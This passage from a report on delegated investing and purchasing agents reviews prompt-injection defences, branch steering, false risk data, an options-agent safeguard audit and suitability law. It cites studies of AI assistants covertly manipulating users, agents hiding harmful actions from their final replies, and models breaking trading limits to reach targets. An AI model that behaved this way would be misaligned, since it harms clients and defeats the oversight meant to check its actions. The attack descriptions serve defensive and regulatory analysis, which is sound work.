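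In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested this design on teams of agents, using five models and 949 attacked tasks per model. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. In the attacks that still worked, one agent copied text from an outside source into its request to another agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. A research agent that briefs a trading agent could make the same mistake. Sending outside text through a separate channel stopped the remaining attacks.

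Most of the improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and only 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, although attackers who adapt their text would probably do better. CaMeL also lowered the completion rate on 112 multi-step professional tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. The planner has to write its program before reading any data, so it cannot adjust when a page contains something unexpected.

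Many plans also contain choices, such as buying a fund only if its fee is below 0.5%. Someone who controls the fee the agent reads can decide whether the agent buys, without giving it any instruction. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that it worked 89.5% of the time against agents with a fixed plan, compared with 94.4% against ordinary agents.

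COBRA gives each branch of the agent's plan its own limits before the agent reads any untrusted text. The limits cover which sites and tools the agent may use and which values it may send. If neither the request nor an approved source supplies a critical value, COBRA asks the client. No attack succeeded against COBRA in its developers' own benchmark, but they counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke one of the plan's limits. They would not have counted an attack in which a seller got the agent to pick a worse product within those limits.

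Zingrillo and colleagues also report that COBRA kept 97% of the useful work done by another fixed-plan agent. But when both ran on Claude Sonnet 5, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks, while an unrestricted agent completed 51.0%.

### A false risk score from an approved tool

Suppose the woman with the mortgage lets her agent invest up to $10,000 in each fund with a risk grade of 1 or 2 out of 5. Her broker has approved a ratings tool for the agent to use. The tool returns a grade of 2 for a fund whose true grade is 4.

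Training the model to rank instructions does not help, and a filter has nothing to remove, because the ratings tool has returned only a number. CaMeL correctly tags the grade of 2 as coming from that tool, confirms that the tool's grades may influence purchases, and continues with the plan. COBRA finds that the source, the broker and the amount are all within the plan's limits. The agent buys the fund even though every defence has worked as designed.

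Separating data from instructions more strictly would not change this, because the agent needs the grade to do its job. Software that stopped grades from influencing purchases would block the false grade but also make the true ones useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise concludes that bad data can corrupt what agents in general do, even when they follow no outside instructions.

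Qu and colleagues propose a broader goal, which they call judgment integrity. An agent's decision J, given a request q and data d, should stay the same when someone adds irrelevant content δ to the data:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

The condition forbids an agent from being swayed by a fund page that calls the fund the experts' favourite. Qu and colleagues find that CaMeL and similar designs do not enforce this condition, because they control an agent's actions but not the reasoning behind its choices. The false risk grade is a harder problem because risk grades are relevant to the decision. An agent that sees only a grade of 2 needs information from another source to tell whether the grade is genuine.

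### Signed data and second sources

A digital signature lets software check who issued a piece of data and whether anyone has changed it since. If someone altered a fund's grade on its way from the ratings firm to the agent, the signature would no longer match and the software could reject it. But if the firm made a mistake, or someone tampered with its database before it signed, the false grade would carry a valid signature. In 2000, a wire service distributed a fake Emulex press release, and the service's signature on that release would also have been valid.

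A second source can catch errors that a signature misses, if it is independent. Suppose two firms each get 1% of grades badly wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one fund in 10,000. If both buy their figures from the same supplier, they may both be wrong about almost one in 100. The broker's software could also calculate the fund's volatility from its past prices, so an attacker would have to falsify the prices as well as the grade.

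The software then needs a rule for disagreements, which will also occur between honest firms. It could use the higher of the two grades, so that an outsider who lowered one would gain nothing. But the client would miss some suitable funds, and a dishonest seller could still exclude a rival's fund by getting one firm to raise its grade. Holding the purchase until someone resolves the disagreement avoids both problems but takes time.

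News is harder to cross-check because a true story may have only one source at first. Several posts that repeat the same false report can also look like independent confirmation. The second-source rule worked in Wang and Saxena's market simulation under the assumption that the second source did not carry the false story.

### Limits, delays and signed purchases

Software limits work even when nobody has noticed that the evidence is false. With the $10,000 cap, the woman would lose $5,000 if the wrongly graded fund fell by half, which is the tenth of her savings she said she could spare. Without the cap, the agent might move all $40,000 of her bond holdings into the fund, and she would lose $20,000 in the same fall.

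Ordinary software has to enforce the limit, because a model may break a limit that appears only in its instructions. In tests by Ling and colleagues, some models did this to reach a return target. In a longer version, some agents followed the rules at first but broke them as their targets rose over 30 periods. Of the 15 academic trading systems that Wang and Saxena reviewed, seven have released code, and none of those seven enforces a position limit or a stop-loss outside the model.

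A limit on each order is also not enough, since an agent can place many small orders. The software must also limit the total holding. A maximum does not protect a client whose agent invests or saves too little, like the client in the house-deposit example, who needed a minimum.

Delays give people time to discover a mistake. Suppose the broker waits a week before moving more than a tenth of an account. If the agent is right to move $10,000 from bonds into shares, the wait costs about $10 in expected return, assuming shares earn 5 percentage points more a year. If the agent has been steered, the same move would cost the woman about $250 a year. The delay would therefore pay for itself if it stopped about one steered move for every 25 sound ones, assuming each steered move would otherwise have lasted a year.

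That calculation holds only if someone uses the week to check. Within minutes, the AP exposed the false tweet sent from its own account, but a false entry in a client's profile could remain after any delay unless the broker asked her about it. Delaying sales is also dangerous when bad news is true. A broker could delay only the changes that add risk, but then false bad news would still make agents sell immediately.

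Some payment protocols let a client sign her purchase instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, released in 2025, calls these signed records "mandates". A client might sign a product type, a maximum price and a deadline. The shop signs the contents and total of the basket, and the companies handling the payment can compare the two records. This makes it harder for anyone to change the product, the price or the recipient after she has signed. It could also help a system like COBRA, which sometimes has to read a price from a web page where an advertisement could imitate that price.

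A valid signature does not show that the agent chose well. GPT-4o was willing to pay about $17 more for $130 headphones when they carried a best-seller claim. If the client had signed a mandate with a $150 limit, paying $147 would still satisfy it. The signature also doesn't protect her if the agent drafts the mandate after reading sellers' pages, because she may sign terms that a seller influenced. More exact terms, such as the cheapest pair with certain features, would protect her better, as long as the software can check those features.

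### The October 2026 audit of options agents

A limit on the size of an order may not limit the loss when an agent trades options. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price until a set date, and the seller must buy the shares if the buyer uses that right. An agent that sells a put with a fixed price of $100 a share and buys another at $95 for protection, collecting $1 a share overall, can lose at most (100 − 95 − 1) × 100, or $400. If it leaves out the second put and the share price falls to zero, it loses about $9,900. Selling a call, which can oblige the seller to supply shares at a fixed price, has no maximum loss if the seller doesn't own the shares.

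Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, audited the safeguards of agents that trade options. They screened 765 GitHub projects, along with brokers' documentation and academic papers, and scored 26 systems on 18 safeguards. The 26 included all eight of the brokers' own agent interfaces that they found.

| What the audit found | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can place orders | 22 of 26 |
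| Can trade without a person having to approve each order | 17 of 26 |
| Can reach an unlimited loss | 13 of 26, including 6 of 8 broker interfaces |
| Enforce a limit outside the model before an order | 10 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Calculate and enforce a maximum loss before an order | 4 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Verify the source of text, or check market data against another source | 0 of 26 |

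An outsider could cause the $9,900 loss without writing anything false. The protective put expires worthless most of the time, so text could accurately describe it as a cost that rarely pays off. Fact-checking would not catch this, and the agent would still expect the share price to rise or hold steady. Four of the 13 systems that can reach an unlimited loss have a size limit, but it does not cap that loss. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that brokers calculate the worst possible loss on the whole order and on each part of it, and reject any order that exceeds the client's limit.

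Client approval did not solve the problem either. At the time of the audit, Interactive Brokers and TradeStation required the client to approve every order, but trades through both could still expose the client to an unlimited loss. Someone approving the trade without its protective put would see an ordinary order that pays money into the account immediately. Tastytrade, another broker, required a test run before each order, but the agent could request and approve the test itself.

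Wang and Saxena audited documented designs and did not attack the systems. They counted a safeguard as missing if no public document mentioned it, so some systems may be safer than their scores suggest. Others may be less safe, because a safeguard counted as present even if a user had switched it off. The best-protected systems had hardly any users. In one of them, the model can only reject trades that ordinary software has already approved. This seems sensible, but even that system does not check what the model reads.

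### Asking the client to approve

A client who approves a trade usually relies on the agent's explanation, which may rest on the same false evidence as the trade. *The Illusion of Choice* (Choi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, tested how well people and agents make decisions using evidence retrieved by an AI system. Each decision had a known correct answer. In some cases the researchers had planted false sources and told the system to present the evidence misleadingly.

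| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in accuracy | 50 points | 28 points |
| Corrected their first decision after new evidence | 40% | 93% |
| Reported manipulation that had not happened | 30% | 48% |

Even after disclosure, only 60% of people in the manipulated group recognised the manipulation. At these rates, if 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were manipulated, clients would identify six of them and wrongly suspect 297 (30%) of the other 990, so only about 2% of their warnings would be right.

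The drops in accuracy probably overstate what an outsider could achieve, because the researchers also controlled the system's instructions. The difference in correction rates may be more useful. Agents usually changed a wrong decision when they received new evidence, while most people did not. A broker might therefore gain more from giving the agent a second source than from asking the client to look at the same evidence again.

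People are also poor at resisting an adviser that works against them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial with 233 participants. In the financial part, participants rated four options, three of them harmful, then discussed them with an AI assistant and rated them again. They moved to a harmful option in about 61% of cases when the assistant had a hidden aim, compared with 28% when it was neutral. The 28% figure comes from the paper's results; its abstract gives 36%. Only 13% of the people who used the manipulative assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive, and 87% found it helpful.

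In that trial, the researchers had told the assistant to influence people covertly. A steered agent has usually been deceived itself, and it may explain a bad trade without pressuring the client. Because of this difference, and because the participants' choices were hypothetical, the trial can't show how often outsiders would succeed. But it suggests that many people will follow a friendly adviser towards a bad option, and a deceived agent has no hidden motive for them to notice.

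Some attacks also hide what the agent has done, so a client who reads only the agent's summary would miss them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to make agents do something harmful without revealing it in their final reply. They succeeded in 8,648 of 272,000 attempts, or about 3%, and at least once against each of the 13 models.

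Approval works better when the client sees figures that the agent did not write. Wang and Saxena recommend sending the confirmation through a channel outside the agent's control, tying it to the exact order and showing the broker's calculation of the maximum loss. If an agent tried to double the woman's holding in shares, the broker could show her that, after the trade, a 30% fall in share prices would cost her more than she can afford, and she could reject it. But if the broker took its figures from the ratings tool with the false grade, the wrong fund would look safe on the confirmation screen.

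### Which defence fits which attack

| Defence | Planted instructions | False evidence | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to rank instructions | Stops most | No effect | No effect |
| Filters | Stops many familiar forms | Little effect | No effect |
| Fixing the plan first | Prevents new steps | Can still choose between planned steps | Capped only if the plan includes limits |
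| Signed data | Shows who wrote the text | Stops forgery and later changes | No effect |
| Independent second source | Little effect | Exposes claims that the other source contradicts | No effect |
| Software limits | Block actions over the limit | Block actions over the limit | Capped, if they limit the possible loss and not just the order size |
| Delays | Allow time to check | Allow time to check | Postponed |
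| Signed purchase mandates | Block payments outside the signed terms | Little effect | Capped at the signed price |
| Client approval | Catches visible departures from the request | Weak without independent figures | Depends on what the client sees |

For a delegated agent that invests, the largest gap is in defences against false evidence. AI laboratories have focused mostly on defending against planted instructions, and their newest models resist most of them. Checking evidence is left to brokers and data providers, and none of the 26 options systems in the audit did it. Until brokers and data providers check evidence, clients depend mainly on limits, which keep the losses from a bad decision affordable but don't improve the decision itself.

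## What the law on financial advice requires

Financial advisers must learn what their clients need and investigate what they recommend, while brokers that only carry out orders usually have neither duty. An agent that a client connects to her brokerage account does not clearly belong to either group, and American regulators have not publicly settled who must make sure its trades suit her.

### Knowing the client

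In the United States, an investment adviser is a fiduciary, which means it must put the client's interests ahead of its own. According to the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), an adviser to an individual must at least make reasonable inquiries about the client's finances, experience, financial sophistication and goals. It must also reasonably believe that the client is able and willing to bear the risk of what it recommends. A client with a mortgage might say that she enjoys taking risks, but her adviser would still have to consider how much she can afford to lose.

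Brokers have a narrower duty under Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI), which has applied since 2020. A broker who recommends a security, an investment strategy or a type of account to a retail customer must have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest, based on a profile that includes the customer's time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance. eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, current to August 2026, shows no amendments since the SEC adopted the rule in 2019.

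FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, has an older suitability rule, Rule 2111. It no longer covers recommendations that fall under Reg BI, so it now matters mostly for institutions. The rule requires less of a broker when the institution can judge investment risks itself and confirms that it is using its own judgement.

In the EU, Article 25 of MiFID II, the main law on investment services, requires firms that give advice or manage portfolios to find out what the client knows about investing, what she wants to achieve, how much risk she will accept and how much she can afford to lose. Under Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, a trade must fit the client's goals and risk tolerance, she must be able to bear any loss financially, and she must have the experience and knowledge to understand the risks. If no investment meets these requirements, the firm may not recommend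 one. A firm that automates its advice remains fully responsible for suitability under the same article.

The UK kept these rules largely intact after leaving the EU. In 2023 its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), added a Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What triggers it | Duty after the first advice |
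|---|---|---|---|
| US fiduciary duty | All clients of an adviser, including institutions | An advisory relationship | Monitoring to the extent the relationship calls for it |
| Reg BI | People investing for personal, family or household purposes | A broker's recommendation | None in general |
| FINRA Rule 2111 | Customers outside Reg BI | A broker's recommendation | None in general |
| MiFID II suitability rules | Retail clients in full, professional clients in part | Advice or portfolio management | A review at least once a year if the firm offers periodic assessments |
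| UK Consumer Duty | Retail customers | Most services for retail customers, with or without advice | Continues for as long as the firm serves the customer |

The EU is also revising its rules through the Retail Investment Strategy, which covers value for money, payments to advisers and marketing through influencers. Lawmakers reached a provisional agreement in December 2025, but firms do not yet have to follow the new rules.

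### What an automated adviser must ask, test and record

A robo-adviser collects a client's details online and uses an algorithm to choose and manage her portfolio. The SEC confirmed in 2017 that registered robo-advisers owe the same fiduciary duty as other advisers, and its staff published guidance on how they might meet it. Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017) reprints the guidance, which offers suggestions rather than binding rules.

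Much of the guidance concerns questionnaires. Staff found that some robo-advisers asked only about age, income and goals, and that nobody followed up when a client's answers conflicted. They suggested that the software alert the client or flag the answers for review. Such a check should catch, for example, a profile that combines a mortgage due in six years with a 20-year horizon, whether the client made a mistake or someone altered the record.

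The staff also suggested testing the code before launch and periodically afterwards, supervising any outside firm that develops or runs it, and preparing for cyberattacks. Similarly, under the EU suitability guidelines of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), a firm should document how its algorithm works, test it, and suspend the advice if an error is likely to make the advice unsuitable.

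Tests like these suit a fixed formula better than a language model that reads the news, because the formula gives the same portfolio whenever the answers and market inputs are the same. An agent could pass every test and later read a slanted post that changes its advice, so testing it without hostile content would miss the main risk. ESMA addressed some of this in its 2024 statement on AI. It warned firms about unreliable output and poor data, and it holds management responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, even if staff used a public chatbot without permission.

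Language-model agents also raise a different disclosure problem from robo-advisers. In 2017, SEC staff worried that clients would think a robo-adviser considered more than their questionnaire answers. A client using a language-model agent may not realise how much it considers beyond her own answers. If forum posts can affect her portfolio, an explanation of how the agent works should probably mention them.

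An adviser also has to keep its information about the client current. The SEC says events such as retirement, a change in marital status or a change in tax law could require a new inquiry. EU firms with a continuing client relationship must have procedures for keeping client information up to date. An agent that rewrites the client's profile after each conversation keeps it current in a sense, but in Wu and colleagues' experiment these rewrites raised a cautious client's recorded risk tolerance.

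Firms must also keep records. When the SEC adopted *Regulation Best Interest*, it required brokers to record certain information they collect from retail customers or give to them. EU firms that give advice must send retail clients a report explaining why the recommendation suits them, normally before they trade. Neither requirement clearly covers every headline and tool result the agent read. Without a record of that content, a firm may be able to show what it recommended but not whether an outsider influenced the recommendation.

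### Who has to protect the data

The SEC says American advisers must investigate an investment well enough that they do not base their advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. It cites a case against a principal of an advisory firm who recommended offshore private funds to clients. It also expects advisers to look more closely at penny stocks and other thinly traded securities, which promoters favour.

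Regulation S-P, another American rule known mainly for privacy, also requires brokers and registered advisers to protect customer records against anticipated threats to their integrity. A stored risk profile would ordinarily be such a record. If an attacker changed it, the firm would have to explain why its safeguards failed.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to protect the authenticity and integrity of their data and to manage risks from technology suppliers. It would probably cover a contracted ratings feed. But data can be authentic and unaltered and still be false, just as a digitally signed document can.

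The US Market Access Rule requires brokers with access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that seem to contain mistakes in price or size. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) still has a chapter on the rule. It applies whether a person or an agent produced the order, but it mainly protects the broker and the market. If the woman's agent sells $10,000 of bonds and buys $10,000 of shares, she has the money and the order is an ordinary size, so the rule gives the broker no reason to block it.

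Article 15 of the EU's AI Act fits the problem more closely, because it covers attacks that corrupt training data or feed a model inputs designed to make it fail. But it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance, but not those that give investment advice, so an agent that invests someone's savings would usually fall outside the article. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems beyond their original start date of August 2026.

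The Act also bans some AI systems that manipulate people, but the ban does not cover someone who manipulates an AI system to harm the person it works for.

None of these laws sets the technical standard for how an agent receives its data. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, point out that platform providers make up the board that governs the Model Context Protocol, and that user organisations have no formal standing there. They contrast this with SEC rulemaking, which outsiders can formally challenge. The companies on that board would decide whether the protocol required proof of where a headline came from.

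### A licensed robo-adviser with false data

Suppose a licensed robo-adviser receives a false risk grade like the one in the previous section through another firm's ratings feed, and buys the speculative fund for the woman with the mortgage. Suitability duties clearly apply to the robo-adviser, because it advises her and manages her money, but it is less clear whether it has broken them.

The SEC notes that courts have found simple negligence enough to violate the relevant part of the Advisers Act, even if the adviser intended no harm. American law does not require advisers to guarantee their data, so a case would depend on whether the adviser took reasonable care.

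The robo-adviser could argue that it chose a reputable supplier and had no reason to doubt this grade. It could add that hardly anyone in the industry does more. None of the 26 options-trading systems in Wang and Saxena's audit checked market data against another source.

Following industry practice is not always enough, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for storm losses because their boats lacked working radios, although such radios were not yet standard equipment. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he compared the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Omitting the precaution is negligent if:

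B < P × L

Neither case concerned financial advice, and the SEC does not have to use this formula, but it gives an idea of how strong the client's argument could be. Suppose a second source of grades costs $200,000 a year and the robo-adviser has 100,000 clients with accounts like hers. If false grades doubled each client's holding in shares for a year, the loss would be equivalent to $250 per client, or $25 million in total. The second source would be worth buying if the yearly chance of such a failure were above 0.8%. If the firm would normally discover the problem within a month, the loss would be about $2.1 million and the threshold would rise to 9.6%.

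Evidence that the grade looked wrong would help the client's case. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Claude occasionally noticed that the risk grades seemed reversed, then relied on other false figures anyway. If a robo-adviser's logs contained a similar remark, the client could argue that the firm had ignored a warning. Some products should prompt doubt even without such a remark. The SEC says that leveraged exchange-traded products may be unsuitable for retail clients without a specific short-term goal, and that they need daily monitoring. A firm that bought a cautious saver a fund with triple exposure to the Nasdaq would struggle to defend the purchase on the grounds that a data feed had labelled the fund safe.

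A robo-adviser would find it harder to excuse a false client profile if a web page altered it than if the client gave false information. Advisers can generally rely on what a client or her representative tells them, and they are not at fault if she misled them. Article 55 of the EU's Delegated Regulation also lets firms rely on what clients provide unless they know, or should know, that it is manifestly outdated, inaccurate or incomplete. These protections exist because the client is the best source of information about herself. If a web page changed the time horizon in her profile to 20 years, she did not provide that information, so the firm would have to defend its own record-keeping.

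Under the SEC's interpretation, the firm and its client can agree on the scope of the service, but a waiver in the firm's terms cannot remove the federal fiduciary duty. The SEC also sees few if any circumstances in which an adviser may use a contract with a retail client to disclaim liability that the law does not allow the client to waive.

### A customer's own agent at a broker

Now suppose she connects an AI company's agent to an ordinary brokerage account, and a slanted post leads the agent to double her holding in shares. The broker receives the order and carries it out. Reg BI applies only when the broker makes a recommendation, so on the plainest reading it does not cover this trade.

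The brokers' terms are written to support that reading. In a 23 June letter to the SEC, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other House Democrats described disclosures in which platforms do not guarantee that an agent's output is suitable and say they do not supervise, monitor or audit the agents. Robinhood had opened its accounts to customers' agents less than four weeks before the letter.

There are good reasons to leave the rule as it is. Self-directed investors choose brokers that charge little and do not question their decisions. If a broker had to judge the suitability of every order, it would have to collect far more information about each customer and refuse some trades that customers wanted. It also cannot see most of what an outside agent read, so it would struggle to judge why the agent placed an order.

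Reg BI expressly covers recommendations of accounts, so a broker that encourages a particular customer to open an account for agents may owe her a duty when it does so. A general advertisement probably would not count as a recommendation. Brokers also suggest tasks for agents, and Robinhood's suggestions include building a portfolio of little-known companies. The more closely a suggestion is tailored to one customer, the more it resembles advice.

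The case for a duty is stronger when the broker supplies the agent, as Robinhood has begun to do. If the built-in agent proposes a trade for the customer to approve, the proposal looks much like a recommendation. If she lets the agent choose and place trades without her approval, the broker may be exercising discretion over her account, and the SEC took the view in 2019 that a broker with unlimited discretion is generally acting as an adviser. Robinhood maintains that hosting an agent is not financial advice, a position that is easier to defend when the customer names the share than when she asks the agent what to buy.

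The AI company might owe her a duty instead. The Advisers Act covers anyone in the business of advising others on securities for compensation. A company that charges a subscription and tells a named client what to buy seems to meet much of that description. But it may sell the same assistant for writing emails and planning holidays, and it may never have held itself out as an adviser. American law also treats impersonal advice, such as a newsletter sent to all subscribers, more leniently, but an agent's advice is hard to call impersonal when it uses the client's balance and mortgage date.

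Regulators raised many of these questions in 2026 without resolving them. In February, Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, asked whether a model would have to register as an adviser and how the SEC would supervise it, according to Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue*. In May, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that firms are responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, 2026).

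This principle is easiest to apply when a robo-adviser runs its own model. It is harder with a customer's agent because, as the blog elmerdata.ai (2026) points out in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, the broker provides the account, another company provides the model, and the customer connects them. All three could be said to have deployed the agent.

In their letter, the House Democrats asked Atkins 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July. They wanted to know whether using an outside agent changes a broker's duties, when a developer must register, and whether the SEC had assessed the risks of prompt injection and manipulated information. By 13 August, elmerdata.ai had found no public reply. The SEC did not have to publish one, because the letter was a request from members of the minority party. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) argues that questions about responsibility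 and supervision became immediate once AI assistants could place trades.

The lawmakers also urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics, which it withdrew in June 2025. The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest when they used predictive technology to interact with investors. It could have helped if a broker designed its agent to make customers trade too often, but it would have done much less about steering by third parties, because a stranger's false post does not create a conflict of interest at the broker.

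FINRA has mostly applied its existing rules. On 27 January it published observations on AI agents, including the risk that they act beyond their intended authority, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider limits on what agents can do. But FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* creates no new requirements and concerns agents that member firms use, so it gives little guidance on customers' own agents.

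European brokers that only carry out orders have a similar exemption. For simple products such as listed shares, a broker does not have to assess suitability if the client initiated the service and the broker warned her that it would not do so. For complex products such as options, the broker must check whether she has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. That check may be of little use when her agent chooses the trade, since she could pass on her own knowledge without examining the order.

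The UK's Consumer Duty gives the customer a better argument because it covers brokers that give no advice. She could argue that a broker that invites agents into its accounts should foresee that some will read false posts. The broker could answer that she chose the agent and that firms do not have to protect customers from risks they understood and accepted. The outcome might depend on whether the broker had explained that other people's posts could change her trades, which is a separate risk from shares falling in value.

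### A company's procurement agent

Suitability law gives almost no protection to a company whose agent buys the wrong machine, because the machine is not a security and neither its seller nor the agent's developer is giving investment advice. If the agent reads a slanted sales page and concludes that the cheaper machine will save as much energy as the better one, the company has to rely on contract law and its own controls.

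The purchase itself is normally binding. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The company may be able to cancel the contract or claim damages if the seller misrepresented the machine or broke a warranty. The company's case is much weaker if the page was accurate and its own agent misread the numbers. In Wang's tests of software tools, some models chose a service that could not handle the buyer's file even though the listing gave the correct size limit.

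Listed American companies have a legal duty that resembles a client's mandate. Their accounting controls must give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. In 2018, the SEC reported on nine companies that had lost a total of nearly $100 million to fraudsters whose emails posed as executives or suppliers. It brought no charges, but warned companies to consider such threats when designing their controls. An agent that pays an invoice because of a hidden instruction would raise the same concern. An agent that buys a slightly worse machine within its budget probably would not, because management authorised it to choose.

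Other rules apply if the company's agent invests spare cash, though Reg BI still does not, because the company is not a person investing for household purposes. A broker that recommends a bond to the company falls under FINRA Rule 2111, while an adviser owes the company a fiduciary duty. According to the SEC, an adviser to an institution mainly has to understand the investment mandate it received, and need not study the client's whole financial position.

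The EU gives small companies more protection than the United States does. MiFID II automatically treats a company as a professional client if it meets two of three size tests: €20 million in assets, €40 million in turnover and €2 million in its own funds. Smaller companies are normally retail clients. A bakery with €100,000 to invest would therefore get a full suitability assessment from an adviser in France, but Reg BI would not cover it in the United States.

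### Laws that reach the manipulator

Someone who posts false news to move a share price breaks the law whether people or AI agents read it. SEC Chairman Atkins has said that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium" (JD Supra, *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI*). The main American provision, SEC Rule 10b-5, bans false statements of material fact, misleading half-truths and fraudulent schemes in connection with buying or selling securities. Authorities must show that the person acted knowingly or, in most courts, recklessly.

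For decades, courts have dealt with people who publish false news that moves share prices. Mark Jakob, who wrote the fake Emulex press release in 2000, made about $240,000 and received a 44-month prison sentence. In 2015, the SEC charged a Scottish trader, James Craig, with posting false tweets from accounts that imitated research firms. One tweet sent a company's shares down 28% before trading stopped.

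The agents' orders do not change the poster's liability much. Because the orders are genuine, as Wang and Saxena observe, rules against fake orders fit poorly, and a prosecutor would more naturally rely on the ban on false statements. The attacker in their study pays less than a cent per post, so the law has to deter someone who can afford to try many times.

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation is easier to apply to careless posters because it covers people who spread false or misleading signals about a financial instrument if they knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false or misleading. It also covers those who take a position, publish an opinion in the media and profit from the effect without disclosing their interest. But the regulation mainly concerns instruments that trade on European markets, so a misleading page about an unlisted fund would more likely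 fall under rules on financial promotions or consumer protection.

These laws cover hidden instructions less clearly than false news, because text that tells an agent to prefer a fund may contain no factual claim. A prosecutor could call it part of a fraudulent scheme under Rule 10b-5, or a form of deception under Article 12 if it affected a market price. Defendants might reply that they deceived nobody, since no person read the text. In English criminal law, the Fraud Act 2006 partly addresses that defence, because under it a person can make a false representation to a device that responds without human involvement.

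Slanted but truthful content, such as an accurate remark that protective puts usually expire worthless, is often lawful. But if an issuer, underwriter or dealer pays someone to promote a security, American law requires that person to disclose the payment, even if everything they write is true.

For ordinary purchases, consumer law bans deceptive practices and, in the United States, EU and UK, fake reviews. EU law also requires online marketplaces to disclose when payment has affected a product's ranking. The usual test under these laws is how a practice would affect a typical consumer. It is unclear how a court would apply this test to a sentence that no shopper would notice but that reliably changes an agent's choice. The seller could argue that the sentence misled nobody, while the shopper could argue that she used the agent to make her decision and the seller knew it. The shopper's argument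 seems to fit the purpose of consumer law better, particularly if the seller hid the text from people.

### Who bears the loss

The manipulator ought to pay, but he may be anonymous, abroad or broke. The SEC can make a wrongdoer give up his profits and sometimes passes the money to victims. But the profits may be much smaller than the damage, because one post can harm many clients even if its author trades only a few shares.

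A client who sues under Rule 10b-5 normally has to show that she relied on the false statement. American courts can presume reliance when the statement was public and the shares trade in an efficient market, because the price reflects the false statement. Shares in small, thinly traded companies often fail that test, and these are the shares whose prices promotions move most easily. Victims of such promotions may therefore have to prove that their agent read a particular post, and they would lack the best evidence if the agent kept no record of what it read.

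She might claim against her adviser instead. The US Supreme Court held in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979) that clients cannot sue for damages under the Advisers Act's fraud provisions, though they can seek to cancel the contract and recover what they paid for the advice. Clients therefore usually have to claim for investment losses under state law, often in arbitration. In the UK, an individual can sue over a breach of the FCA's suitability rules but not over a breach of the Consumer Duty alone. She can still take a complaint under the Duty to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to compensate her.

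Even a successful claim covers only a loss she can prove. If false data doubled her holding of shares and prices then fell by 30%, a tribunal could compare her account with a suitable portfolio and award her the extra $3,000 she lost. If prices rose instead, she would have little or nothing to claim, because the unsuitable risk would have made her money.

The client of a self-directed broker is in the weakest position. Rules requiring refunds of unauthorised payments offer little help, because she gave the agent authority to trade and the money bought what the order specified. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers when a US broker fails, replaces missing cash and securities but does not cover a fall in their value. The broker's disclaimers may not remove all its duties under securities law, but they give her another argument to overcome.

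Suing the agent's developer would also be difficult. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers items that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim under it for injury, property damage and destroyed data, but not for a purely financial loss such as a bad trade. She would have to sue in contract or negligence instead, and the developer's terms may limit what she can recover. She will bear the loss herself unless she can show that the developer, the broker or an adviser broke a duty to her.

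## Suitability as a check outside the model

Most legal claims can only compensate a client after she has lost money. A broker could also apply the suitability test earlier, to stop an unsuitable order. A separate program would compare each order with what the client needs and can afford to lose, without having to work out whether anyone had misled the agent. *Sell Me This Stock* similarly concludes from its tests with false market data that safe use needs a suitability check against a data source the agent cannot influence.

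The US Market Access Rule requires brokers to check credit and order size before an order reaches an exchange. Wang and Saxena based the pre-trade limits they looked for in options systems on that rule. Brokers could run a suitability check at the same point, with limits that differ from client to client.

### What the program needs

The program reads the agent's proposed order, the client's confirmed profile and risk data for each product. The agent may read the profile but cannot change it, and the risk data comes from a different supplier than the agent's own data. The program works out what the whole portfolio would look like after the order. It then passes the order, refers it to the client or a member of staff, or blocks it, using rules like these:

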